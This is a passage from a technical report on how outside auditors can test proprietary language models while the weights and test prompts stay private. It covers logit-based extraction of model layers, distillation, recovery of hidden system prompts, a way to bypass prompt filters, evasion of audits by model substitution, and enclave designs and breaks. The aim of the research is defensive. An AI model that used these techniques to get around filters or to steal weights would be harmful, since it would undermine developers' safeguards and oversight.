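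An outsider could also learn more about the last layer by working out the ellipsoid from outputs than from the subspace, but this takes far more data. The number of outputs needed grows with the square of the hidden dimension. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers calculated that it would take 10.8 million outputs and cost over $150,000 at 2025 prices. A model the size of Llama 3 70B would take 33.6 million outputs and cost over $16 million if each query cost as much as one to GPT-4 Turbo. The calculation would then take thousands of years on the researchers' 64 processors, by a rough extrapolation from much smaller cases. They did recover the ellipsoid for a model with 1 million weights and a hidden dimension of 64. The prices assume an API that returns only a few log-probabilities at a time. An auditor with full lists would need fewer queries, but would still have to collect tens of millions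 of outputs and do the same calculation.

### Copying what a model does

An outsider can also copy a model's behaviour without learning its weights. *JudgeStealer* (2026), a paper on copying models that grade other models' work, distinguishes functionality extraction, which produces a new model that behaves like the original, from component extraction, which recovers weights or details of the design. Outsiders usually copy behaviour by distillation, in which they train another model on the original's replies. Distillation doesn't require probabilities. In Model Leeching, an attack described in the paper, researchers trained a much smaller model to match ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo on a chosen task using only its text. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) also treats queries and replies as sufficient for copying behaviour.

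Token probabilities give a model trained to copy the proprietary one more to learn from than replies alone, because each step supplies a score for every possible token, not just the one in the reply. Three researchers showed in two papers in late 2025 that the difference can be very large in theory.

In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) looked for patterns that extend over many tokens. They built large tables of logits from openly available models, with a row for each opening text and a column for each pairing of a continuation with a possible next token. They could approximate all the rows by combining a much smaller number of them. The shape of the last layer does not explain this, because it restricts only one token at a time. The researchers could even generate a coherent reply to a prompt without submitting it, by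 combining the model's outputs for unrelated or meaningless prompts. They warn that someone might use this to get around filters that block dangerous prompts.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025), by the same researchers, contains a proof that such a pattern makes a model learnable. It rests on two main assumptions:

- The learner can submit any text and receive the log-probability of every possible next token.
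- The model's logit tables are close, on average, to tables of rank d, meaning tables in which every row is a combination of d basic rows.

Under these conditions, an algorithm can produce a new model whose distribution of texts is close to the original's, though it doesn't copy the original's weights. The number of queries and the computing time grow polynomially rather than exponentially with the vocabulary size, the length of the text and d. By contrast, learning a model from random samples of its text is probably intractable in the worst case, even when d is only 2, because such a model can encode a well-known problem that computer scientists believe is too hard to solve efficiently.

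The theorem is far from a practical method of theft. Its proof requires the approximation error to shrink as 1/dᶜ, where C is a sufficiently large constant. When Golowich and colleagues measured the error on OLMo2-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, it shrank only as 1/d⁰·¹. At that rate, d must grow about 1,000 times larger to halve the error, whereas doubling d would be enough if C were 1. The researchers also tried a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million weights that writes children's stories. The copy, which had a rank of 4,000, produced readable but odd sentences, including one about a baby bear who "still soundly looked down the newspaper".

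Distillation is the more realistic threat, but it doesn't require logits, since an auditor who sees only text could also train a model on the replies. Access to logits should make each reply more useful for that purpose, though none of these papers measures how much it would lower the cost of copying a leading commercial model.

### Hidden prompts and private images

The probability of the next token depends on all the text before it, including text the user can't see. Many commercial services start each conversation with a hidden system prompt containing the developer's instructions. Recovering such text from a model's output is called inversion. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained a program to do this from the probabilities for a single next token. The program recovered 27% of test prompts to Llama-2 7B word for word.

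In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts using the probabilities from many steps of the reply, because some parts of a prompt only begin to affect the output later on. For Llama 2 Chat, they recovered 51% of prompts exactly, compared with 23% for the best earlier method. Because the logits follow a low-dimensional pattern, the program needs only about as many log-probabilities per step as the model has hidden dimensions. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that would mean around 4,600 instead of 100,277.

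Those results are for prompts similar to the ones the program had trained on. With unfamiliar kinds of prompt, it recovered 60% of coding requests to Llama 2 Chat but only 13% of prompts from ordinary conversations. The newer Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert, and the program exactly recovered 33% of familiar prompts, 22% of coding requests and 5% of conversational prompts. Nazir and colleagues suspect this is because Llama 3 Instruct had more thorough safety and instruction training. They also report strong results in recovering hidden system prompts.

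An auditor may be able to use token probabilities to reconstruct a system prompt that the developer wants to keep private. Anyone else who obtains the recorded log-probabilities may also be able to reconstruct the auditor's test prompts, so those records need as much protection as the prompts themselves.

Logits can leak information about images in a similar way. In *What do your logits know?*, a study from Apple, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three openly available models that process both images and text whether a certain object was in a picture, and told them to answer in one word. They then trained simple classifiers to predict other facts about the picture from the logits for that word. The table gives the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The colour test used computer-generated scenes with eight possible colours, and the person test used photographs with a question about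 something else.

| Information available to the classifier | Colour of the object in the question | Whether the photo contains a person |
|---|---|---|
| None (chance) | 12% | 50% |
| Two highest logits | 14% | 50% |
| Top 20 logits for each query | 48% | 58% |
| Several hundred of the highest logits | 85% | 92% |
| The model's internal activations | 85% | 94% |

With several hundred logits, the classifier was almost as accurate as one that could read the model's internal activations. The question sometimes named the object's colour, but the researchers could also predict colours, sizes and materials that it didn't mention, though less accurately. In two of the tests on computer-generated scenes, a classifier trained on about 100 queries did better than chance, and accuracy levelled off at around 5,000 queries.

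This leak reveals information about the image and doesn't help anyone reconstruct the model. It is harmless when auditors supply their own images, since they already know what is in them. It matters if an audit uses images from real users, or if the logits go to people who aren't allowed to see the images.

### Training data

The memorisation audits described earlier use token probabilities to test whether a model can reproduce a given text. Developers may see the same result as a leak, especially if the text is private or under copyright. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) propose measuring the worst case from the rank of each correct token in the model's list of probabilities. If the correct token has rank r, even ideal decoding settings would produce it with a probability of at most 1/r. Multiplying these limits gives a limit for the whole passage. For example,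 if the correct tokens of a five-token passage rank 1, 1, 2, 1 and 3, the probability of producing it is at most 1/6, so extracting it would take at least six attempts on average.

In tests of Llama-3.1-8B on passages from books, an ideal attacker could expect to extract 20% of the passages within 2³² (about 4.3 billion) attempts each. The share fell to 0.4% for a version trained to follow instructions and then to avoid verbatim copying, and to 0.03% when limits on API access were added. These figures overstate what a real attacker could do, because the ideal attacker already has the full text and knows the rank of every token.

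Two common privacy measures do not rule out this kind of leak. Membership inference tests whether an outsider can tell that a particular text was in the training data. Differential privacy is a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model. Both concern how much a text changes the model, while extraction depends on how likely the model is to produce the text. A model may give a famous passage a high probability even if removing one copy from the training data would change almost nothing. Liu, Evans and Xiong prove that a model can do well on measures of a text's influence and badly on measures of extraction, or the reverse. In their experiments, some texts were easy to extract even though they had not been in the training data.

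### How serious is each loss?

Leaks about inputs and training data need their own privacy rules, even if nothing about the model is exposed. Leaks about the model itself fall into four grades, from least to most serious.

| What the developer loses | What an outsider gains | What researchers have achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture facts | The hidden dimension, a rough idea of the model's size, signs of an update | Carlini and colleagues found the hidden dimensions of five commercial models for $1 to $800 each |
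| One layer | The last layer, except for the choice of coordinates | Carlini and colleagues recovered it for ada and babbage for under $20 in total |
| Abilities | A different model that imitates some of the original's behaviour | Distillation works from text alone; Golowich and colleagues tested their learning method on a very small model |
| All the weights | The model itself, to run, study and alter in private | Full recovery has worked only on small, simple networks |

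An outsider can't recover a model's full weights from its last layer or from a distilled copy. Knowing the last layer does not reveal the one before it, and a distilled model has its own weights, which may be nothing like the original's. Carlini and colleagues list several reasons why existing methods for recovering whole networks fail on commercial language models. Those methods rely on tiny changes to the input, which are impossible when the input consists of tokens. They also can't handle several standard parts of a language model, and they have only worked on networks many times smaller.

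For a developer deciding whether to share logits, the most important risk is probably that someone will use them to copy the model's abilities. Architectural details may interest competitors, and a single layer has little known use, but a good imitation could compete with the original, and whoever trains it can decide whether it refuses harmful requests. Withholding logits doesn't prevent copying, because text alone is enough for distillation. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether recovering part of a model poses any greater threat than distillation through ordinary access.

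The danger also depends on how much output the auditor receives. A few thousand full lists of logits are enough to expose the last layer, so a cap that still allowed a useful audit would rarely protect that layer. Distillation requires enough varied examples of what the model can do, and an audit limited to a few hundred harmful requests would provide a poor sample of its other abilities.

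## Can a restricted API give auditors enough?

A restricted API can let auditors measure the probability of some exact wordings and estimate, by sampling, how often common harms occur. It is much less useful for checking strict limits on free text. Public APIs have become less helpful to auditors since 2025 because several of the newest models return no token probabilities.

### What the public APIs return

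As of November 2026, customers could not get log-probabilities from GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Using GPT-6*. OpenAI provides log-probabilities, and lets customers set temperature and top-p, only if the customer turns off reasoning, the hidden text that a model generates before its answer. Customers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Terra uses reasoning by default, so an auditor who turned it off to see the probabilities would be testing a configuration that many customers don't use.

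Google introduced log-probabilities on Vertex AI, its cloud service, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). In December 2025, customers could request between 1 and 20 candidates per token, according to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*. By April 2026, customers were reporting that such requests to Gemini 3 and 3.1 had stopped working, in a thread on Google's developer forum titled *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* Another customer, J_Kvt, asked whether this was a fault in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*. The reply was that Google intended the change and that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities, but it left open whether later models would.

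Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* explains how to use Claude models with software written for OpenAI's API. It lists the log-probability and logit-bias settings as "ignored".

| Company | Models | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| Google | Gemini 3.X | None |
| Google | Some older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash | Up to 20 candidates per token |
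| Anthropic | Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | None |

Researchers disagree about how many log-probabilities commercial APIs usually return. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Identified-Set Geometry of Distributional Model Extraction under Top-K Censored API Access*, write that they typically return the top 5 or top 20. Others wrote in July 2026 that most return only the value for the chosen token. Providers already varied in March 2025, when Cai, Shi and colleagues compared 11 of them in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, including several that sell access to other companies' open models. Two returned the top 20, three the top 5, two only the chosen token and four nothing. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.X return less than either description suggests.

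Access can also change without warning. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, customers reported that requesting two or more alternatives per token caused server errors on several GPT-5 models. One customer later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4, but the same request to its smaller version still failed. An auditor who wants to repeat a test after each update needs a more stable interface.

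OpenAI's API also gives auditors only some of the log-probabilities they need. *Create a model response*, the reference page for OpenAI's main API, lists log-probabilities as an optional output for the model's own messages but not for the prompt. An auditor therefore can't add a harmful reply to the prompt and read its probability in one pass. The auditor would have to go through the reply one token at a time, which works only if the API will continue an unfinished reply and each token appears in the list of alternatives it returns.

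### What a top-k limit hides

A top-k limit makes it harder to recover the last layer, because the regular pattern described earlier is easiest to find in full lists of logits. But the limit also hides unlikely tokens from auditors, and harmful replies often begin with such tokens.

Nie and colleagues calculated how much a top-k list leaves unknown. If the API returns log-probabilities, a customer can convert them to probabilities, add them up and subtract the total from 1. In the earlier four-word example, a top-2 list would show "all" at 0.44 and "the" at 0.33. The probabilities of the other two words must add up to 0.23, but the customer can't tell what each one is.

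If the API returned raw logits instead, the customer would not even know the total probability of the hidden tokens. It could be anything from zero to

(n − k) · exp(uₖ) / (S + (n − k) · exp(uₖ))

where n is the size of the vocabulary, uₖ is the lowest visible logit and S is the sum of the exponentials of the visible logits. In the example, the upper limit is 4.92 / (5.78 + 4.92), or 0.46, which is twice the true value.

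The researchers measured both quantities on a version of Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 600 million weights and a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens. With the top 20 log-probabilities, the hidden tokens had an average total probability of 0.176. With raw logits, the upper limit on that total averaged 0.908 for the top 20 and 0.809 for the top 100.

An API that returns only the 20 most likely tokens at each step restricts some audits more than others. If every token of a harmful reply is in the top 20, an auditor can calculate the reply's probability exactly. If a token is missing, the auditor still knows that this token is no more likely than the 20th. Suppose the first token of the reply is missing and the 20th token has a probability of 0.0001. The whole reply then has a probability of at most 0.0001, so it would pass a limit of one in 1,000, but the auditor could not tell from the same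 list whether it passes a limit of one in a million.

A top-20 list is a bigger problem for a search for harmful replies. BOA, the search program described earlier, considers up to 512 candidates at each step, about 25 times as many as the list contains. Adding up the probabilities of all harmful replies is harder still, because the hidden share of probability grows with every token. If the hidden tokens held 17.6% of the probability at each step, a reply would have only a 14% chance of staying within the visible tokens for ten steps, and a calculation based on those tokens would miss the other 86% of the probability. The hidden share at each step will differ from model to model, and it may be much lower for a large model that concentrates its probability on fewer tokens.

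The hidden tokens don't matter if the service never samples them. If it uses top-p sampling with p = 0.95 and the 20 visible probabilities add up to at least 0.95, no hidden token can appear in a reply. To rely on this, the auditor has to know the decoding settings and whether the API returns probabilities from before or after it applies them.

### Removing logit bias

Carlini and colleagues used logit bias to reconstruct full lists of logits, so removing logit bias from an API protects the model's last layer. Removing it also takes away an easy way to audit calibration, which is how closely a model's probabilities match how often its answers are correct. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are correct.

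*Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to measure calibration without seeing any probabilities. The model must answer each question with A or B, whichever has the higher logit. If A's probability is s, its logit is higher than B's by log(s / (1 − s)). The auditor chooses a threshold t and uses logit bias to lower A's logit by log(t / (1 − t)). The model then answers A only if s is at least t. For a threshold of 0.9, the reduction is log 9, or about 2.2.

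Each query reveals only whether one probability is above one threshold. The auditor can estimate the model's overall calibration error by using different thresholds for different questions. Plaud and colleagues tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, set up to imitate a restricted API. One query per question was about as accurate as using four or five to reconstruct each hidden probability. The researchers also used the answers to choose a temperature that improved calibration. With 1,024 original questions, they achieved over 98% of the improvement possible with full access to the probabilities.

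The method needs more questions than one with full access. By the researchers' bounds, an auditor must ask about 5.7 times as many questions to halve the squared error of the calibration estimate, or 2.8 times as many if the auditor can see the probabilities.

Like a threshold audit, this method tests whether a probability is above a limit. It works only for questions with two possible answers, so it can't measure the chance of a harmful reply in free text. It also needs an API that accepts logit bias.

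Even an API that returns only the chosen token's log-probability, with no logit bias, reveals something about the model's design. In July 2026 researchers used these values and the delay before the first token to estimate the size of 32 open models. Their estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average, or 9% for mixture-of-experts models. For models with more than 3 billion weights, they estimated the number of layers and the total number of weights to within 53%. These estimates are rougher than the nearly exact hidden dimensions that Carlini and colleagues obtained, so restricting the API this way does help, but it can't hide the response time, which any customer can measure.

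### Rounding and noise

A developer can also round the log-probabilities or add random noise to them. Either makes the pattern left by the last layer less precise, but it also makes the auditor's results less precise, because small errors in the log-probabilities add up over a reply.

If the API rounds each token's natural log probability to the nearest 0.1, each value is off by up to 0.05. In the worst case, the total for a 100-token reply would be off by 5, and the calculated probability by a factor of about 150. Most rounding errors would cancel out, though, so a typical result would be off by a factor of about 1.3. Rounding to the nearest 0.001 would change the reply's calculated probability by at most about 5%.

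Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each token's natural log probability would typically put the calculated probability of a 100-token reply off by a factor of 2.7. That might be acceptable if the reply is 1,000 times less likely than the limit, but not if it is close to the limit. If the API adds new noise to every request, both auditors and attackers can reduce the error by repeating a query and averaging the results. Neither can do this if the API always adds the same noise to the same query.

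### Copying from logits and copying from text

Developers also restrict log-probabilities to make distillation harder. Nie and colleagues tested how well this works. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on school maths problems, which raised its accuracy on a standard test from 4.0% to 44.6%. They treated this gain as the developer's private ability and tried to transfer it to a fresh copy of the original model. The copy learned from different kinds of output for the same set of problems:

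| What the copy learned from | Accuracy | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k log-probabilities | 8.8% | 12% |
| Full logits | 26.9% | 56% |
| Generated solutions | 43.0% | 96% |

Full logits helped the copy much more than top-k values, but worked solutions in ordinary text helped most. In the first two rows, the copy learned from the trained model's predictions on the maths problems but not from the solutions that model generated. In the third, it learned from 2,000 solutions with all the steps written out. The copy trained on full logits came very close to the trained model's probabilities on ordinary text, yet it gained only about half of that model's maths ability. The trained model's predictions about the wording of a problem evidently contained less of the skill than a worked solution did.

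This is evidence against treating logits as the main danger, because every customer receives text, and here text alone was enough to copy almost the whole skill. Combining generated solutions with logits raised recovery to 103%, so the copy did slightly better than the model it learned from, but text had left little for the logits to add.

Top-k limits did not protect every skill equally. In a similar experiment with programming problems, a copy trained on top-k values recovered 46% of the gain, compared with 44% for one trained on full logits and 100% for one trained on generated text. The difference between 46% and 44% is smaller than the variation between training runs. In another maths experiment, a copy trained on top-k values for unrelated Wikipedia text recovered 28% of the gain, more than the copy trained on top-k values for maths problems.

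It is uncertain how far these results apply to leading commercial models. Qwen3-0.6B is much smaller, and both skills were narrow. The copy also started from the same original model, an advantage someone copying a commercial model would not normally have. The generated solutions showed every step, whereas OpenAI returns a model's reasoning only in encrypted form. A copier who sees only final answers would learn less from text, which could make logits more valuable. Still, the experiment shows that hiding logits is weak protection if the full solutions remain visible.

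### Query budgets and vetted accounts

A query budget limits how much material a customer can collect for distillation or for recovering parts of the model, but it also limits how rare a harm an auditor can detect. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, another thread on Google's forum, a customer using Gemini 1.5 Flash reported reaching the daily limit on requests with log-probabilities after three calls. At that rate, an auditor would need more than 100 days to get one reply to each of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts. Sampling those prompts for a harm with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 940,000 replies, as calculated earlier. Nie and colleagues transferred a narrow skill with only 2,000 solutions, so a budget large enough for a sampling audit would not prevent that kind of copying.

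The content of the queries may matter more than their number. Replies to dangerous requests reveal little about a model's other abilities, but someone might effectively learn the dangerous skill from thousands of them. A developer could set a separate query limit for each subject, or give auditors more log-probabilities for a short list of agreed prompts. The second option suits an audit of exact wordings but prevents the auditor from following up on unexpected results.

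A developer can give vetted accounts more access than other users get. This is a form of structured access, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and decides what each type of user can do with it. The technology is ordinary. One customer on OpenAI's forum described getting an error message because they lacked permission to request log-probabilities from a particular model, so OpenAI can apparently restrict this feature through permissions. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide doesn't mention any exception for researchers or auditors.

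A vetted account could give the auditor full logits, which would remove the top-k problem. This would expose the model's last layer to the auditor, but the developer would know who had the data and could set contractual penalties for misusing it. The auditor would be less independent, however, because the developer chooses who gets an account, can withdraw it, and always knows which queries belong to the audit.

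### Would an audit look like an attack?

Developers can also monitor traffic for signs that someone is copying the model. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes a program that examines queries in batches, because a single query from an attacker often looks harmless. The program converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how far a batch of 1,500 queries differs from the service's normal traffic. The developer sets the alarm threshold using past traffic and needs no examples of attacks.

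The researchers tested the detector on 14 pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones:

| Share of attack queries in the batch | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The tests did not include audits, but the detector would probably flag one, because it flags any large difference from normal traffic, whatever the customer's intentions. Hundreds of requests about weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, each repeated thousands of times, would look very different from ordinary use. Attack queries based on Wikipedia text were among the hardest to detect because they resembled normal queries, so an audit could easily stand out more than some real attacks.

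A false alarm could disrupt the audit if the developer responds by blocking the auditor's account or returning less information. The auditor could mix the test prompts with ordinary queries, but this greatly increases the number of queries needed. Testing for a harm with a probability of even 1 in 100 takes about 94,000 replies across the StrongREJECT prompts. If these made up only 5% of the auditor's traffic, the total would be nearly 1.9 million queries. The detector would still flag more than half of the batches if it worked as well as it did in the tests.

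The simple solution is for the developer to exempt the auditor's account from the alarm. This keeps the alarm from interrupting the audit, but the developer has to know in advance which account the auditor will use.

### The developer can read the prompts

An API solves only half of the mutual privacy problem, because the developer can still read the auditor's prompts. Some monitoring requires this, since a detector needs access to queries to compare their meaning. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misalignment, and an audit designed to provoke bad behaviour might trigger those alerts too.

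The developer can promise not to keep the prompts, as OpenAI does in its zero data retention programme for organisations. An auditor can put such a promise in a contract but can't check through the API that the developer has honoured it. To be safe, the auditor would have to use new prompts in the next audit, which would make its results harder to compare with those of earlier audits.

Restricting the output does not help with this problem. A vetted account makes it worse in one respect, because it separates the test prompts from everyone else's queries, so the developer knows exactly which prompts to study.

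### Which model is answering?

An auditor also can't tell from an ordinary API whether the replies come from the model the public uses. Cai and colleagues studied this as model substitution, in which a provider advertises one model and secretly runs another, usually to save money. The substitute could be a smaller model or a quantised version of the advertised one, which stores the same weights with less precision. Either could pass an ordinary quality check and still differ from the advertised model in how often it produces rare harmful replies.

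The researchers found that tests based on text could easily miss a substitution:

- Programs trained to distinguish the text of full-precision and quantised models were right about half the time, no better than guessing.
- Scores on standard tests were often too similar to tell the versions apart. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% and its quantised version 77.8%.
- A statistical comparison of replies detected some complete substitutions in larger models, but it did no better than chance when only 20% of the replies came from the quantised model.

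Asking a model for its name did not help either, since models rarely gave reliable technical details about themselves and a hidden instruction could change their answers. Checking for identical outputs also failed. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several services and ran nominally the same models on their own machines, always choosing the most likely token. No service's outputs matched theirs exactly, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

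Log-probabilities are a much better test, because even small changes to the weights alter them. They also vary slightly between machines, so an auditor has to allow for some difference. The larger obstacle is that the auditor needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Auditors can get one for an open model, but for a proprietary model they would need the weights that the developer wants to protect. The subspace check described earlier avoids the need for a trusted copy by comparing the model's outputs with each other, but it needs far more log-probabilities than a top-20 list provides.

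A dishonest provider could also recognise the audit and send only the auditor's queries to the advertised model. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could do this by matching incoming prompts against known test questions, and it could return genuine log-probabilities with its replies. If the auditor used a vetted account, the provider could easily identify the queries by the account. The auditor would get accurate numbers for a model that the public never uses, and no analysis of those numbers would reveal the substitution. Cai and colleagues consider secure hardware the most robust solution because it can produce evidence of which software and weights are running. It works only if the provider agrees to install it and gives auditors a way to check that evidence.

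## How does an enclave protect weights during an audit, and how have enclaves been broken?

An enclave can run a developer's model on an auditor's test prompts without showing the weights to the auditor, the prompts to the developer, or either to the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and signs a report on the software running there, so both sides can check that software before they send anything. An enclave doesn't limit what the audit's results reveal about the model. In 2025 and 2026, researchers broke the enclaves of Intel and AMD, the main makers of server processors, in some cases with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

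Most enclaves for large models are confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs on a real one. The operator of the real computer, called the host, can normally read everything in the virtual machine. Intel's technology for preventing this is TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Intel will phase out its older technology, SGX, in favour of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

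### From the chip's keys to deletion

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), an account of an enclave audit of a Google model, explains how an enclave's protection starts in the factory. The manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each processor. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. This check stops working if the secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates.

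AMD also ties the signing key to the version of the chip's firmware, its built-in software. Shen and Qin (2026) describe the method in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*. The chip starts from a secret root seed and applies a one-way function, called a hash, over and over, with fewer repetitions for newer versions. In simplified form, if K₁₀ is the secret for version 10, then

K₉ = hash(K₁₀) and K₈ = hash(K₉)

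Version 9 of the firmware can calculate the secrets of older versions, but it can't reverse the hash to find version 10's secret, K₁₀. So if an attacker breaks version 9, an auditor can still trust a report signed with the key for version 10.

When the enclave starts, the processor creates a separate, temporary key and encrypts all of the enclave's memory with it. Software inside the enclave encrypts anything it saves to disk.

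In the next step, called measurement, each layer of software computes a hash of the layer above it before handing over control, from the firmware through the operating system to the program that runs the model. The hash acts as a fingerprint because changing even one character of the software changes the hash. But measurement covers only what the designers chose to include. Shen and Qin cite a 2025 attack in which a malicious host inserted code into an enclave's operating system through configuration tables that were not measured.

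The processor then puts the fingerprints into an attestation report and signs it. The report also contains a public key that the enclave has just generated, which outsiders can use to encrypt data for that enclave alone. The developer and the auditor each carry out three checks:

- The signature leads back to a certificate from the chip's manufacturer.
- The report includes a random number that the checker has just supplied, so it can't be an old report.
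- The fingerprints match the software that both sides agreed to run.

Neither side releases its secrets until then. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes how to do this for the weights. A model's developer sends the weights encrypted and keeps the decryption key in a separate key-management system. The enclave sends its attestation report to that system, which checks the report, encrypts the decryption key with the enclave's public key and sends it to the enclave. The auditor can send the prompts in a similar way.

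The security of the weights depends partly on where the key-management system runs. Putting it in the developer's cloud account is convenient, but anyone who takes over the account can change the rules and decrypt the weights. Running it on the developer's own machine avoids this risk but is difficult to engineer. It can also run inside the enclave, so that the key never leaves. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the research organisation RAND effectively requires this last option for models whose theft would be especially dangerous.

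The guide also suggests keeping the key system offline except when the enclave needs the weights. This suits an audit, which needs them only briefly. After the audit, the developer should withdraw the enclave's permission to get the key. Otherwise, an attacker could restart an old enclave with a known flaw and use it to decrypt the weights.

When the audit ends, the enclave releases the result and shuts down. The processor destroys the temporary memory key, so any remaining data is unreadable.

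### Why reproducible builds matter

A fingerprint is useful only if both sides know which software it belongs to. Suppose the developer shows the auditor the enclave program's source code, then compiles it into a file the machine can run. The auditor can confirm that the enclave is running that file, but the file might contain extra instructions that save the auditor's prompts. If the auditor compiles the program instead, the file could contain extra instructions that save the developer's weights.

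A reproducible build solves this because the same source code always produces an identical file. Each side compiles its own copy and compares the fingerprints. Trask and colleagues point out that a single honest person who finds a mismatch can expose a substitution. Every stage has to be reproducible, including packaging the program with its libraries and operating system.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list two alternatives. The parties can use special tools to compare the compiled file with the source code, or they can adopt a program that an outside group has already built and checked. Neither helps with the lowest layers of the processor's firmware, which are closed, so outsiders can't rebuild them. Trask and colleagues consider this acceptable because every customer gets the same firmware, so the operator can't vary it for a particular auditor.

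The program's fingerprint may not identify the model. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the program is a general loader that can run many models, and the weights arrive later as data. An auditor also needs a fingerprint of the weights to know which model is inside, and matching evidence from the public service to know that the public uses the same one.

### Joining the processor to a GPU

Large language models run mainly on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. A GPU is separate from the main processor, and the host can intercept data passing between them. An operator can attach an ordinary GPU to a processor's enclave, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure because the data travels unencrypted. The stronger option is a GPU with its own enclave features, which NVIDIA first offered with its H100 generation.

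NVIDIA has published few details of how these features work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), by a team from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructs much of the system. When the system starts, the GPU and the driver software in the confidential virtual machine agree on a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. To move data to the GPU, the virtual machine encrypts it and places it in a shared area of memory. The GPU fetches the data and decrypts it inside a protected region of its own memory. A firewall blocks the host from that region and from most of the GPU's controls.

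The GPU also has a burned-in key and produces its own attestation report, with 64 measurement records. The verifier compares these records with a list from NVIDIA and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificates have been revoked. An auditor must therefore check two reports, one from the processor and one from the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the session keys only after these checks succeed.

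*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or protect NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs. Because NVLink is unprotected, a model spread over several H100s has to send data through the host processor to keep it secure. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and NVLink. The NVLink gap matters more for audits of leading models, which are too large for one GPU. The memory is harder to attack because it sits inside the GPU's package, and Gu and colleagues note that opening the package would probably destroy the chip.

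### Who still has to be trusted?

An enclave reduces the number of people who can see the weights and prompts, but both sides still depend on several others:

| Who | What the parties rely on them to do | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Protect the built-in secrets and write sound firmware | Someone forges attestation reports or exploits a hidden flaw |
| The machine's operator | Keep intruders and dishonest staff away from the hardware | Someone attaches a device that reads or alters the memory traffic |
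| Authors of the enclave software | Leave no route for secrets to get out | A bug or hidden function sends out weights or prompts |
| Whoever verifies the attestation | Check the reports honestly and correctly | The verifier approves software that one side never agreed to |
| Whoever runs the key-management system | Release the key only to approved enclaves | Someone decrypts the weights elsewhere |

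One company can fill several of these roles. In Trask and colleagues' audit, Google was the developer, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the attestation report. Because the builds required private signing keys, outsiders could not reproduce them. Some of the code that ran the model was also proprietary, so the auditors couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI, the auditing organisation, knew this and accepted the arrangement. The audit therefore relied on trust in Google much more than the general method requires.

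Trask and colleagues write that the cloud operator and the chip maker would have to collude to break an enclave's guarantees, and that an operator who physically inspected the memory could not recover readable data. The attacks on memory hardware described below contradict both claims, because an operator could carry them out without the chip maker's help.

### What an enclave does not hide

Logits that an enclave releases reveal as much about the model's weights as the same logits from an API. An auditor who receives full lists of logits could still calculate the model's last layer, because encrypting the memory doesn't protect output that leaves the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic state that a confidential model also needs defences against people who try to extract its weights from the deployed system.

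An enclave lets the auditor's calculations run inside it, alongside the model, so the logits don't have to leave. Egress control means setting rules for what information may leave, in what form and how much. For example, a program in the enclave could use the logits to calculate the probability of a harmful reply, compare it with the agreed limit and release only a pass or a fail.

The difference in quantity is enormous. Take a model with the vocabulary of LLaMA 65B, 32,000 tokens, and an audit that checks one 100-token reply to each of the 313 StrongREJECT prompts:

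| What leaves the enclave | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Full logits for every token | 2 GB |
| One probability for each prompt | 1.3 kB |
| A pass or fail for each prompt | 40 bytes |

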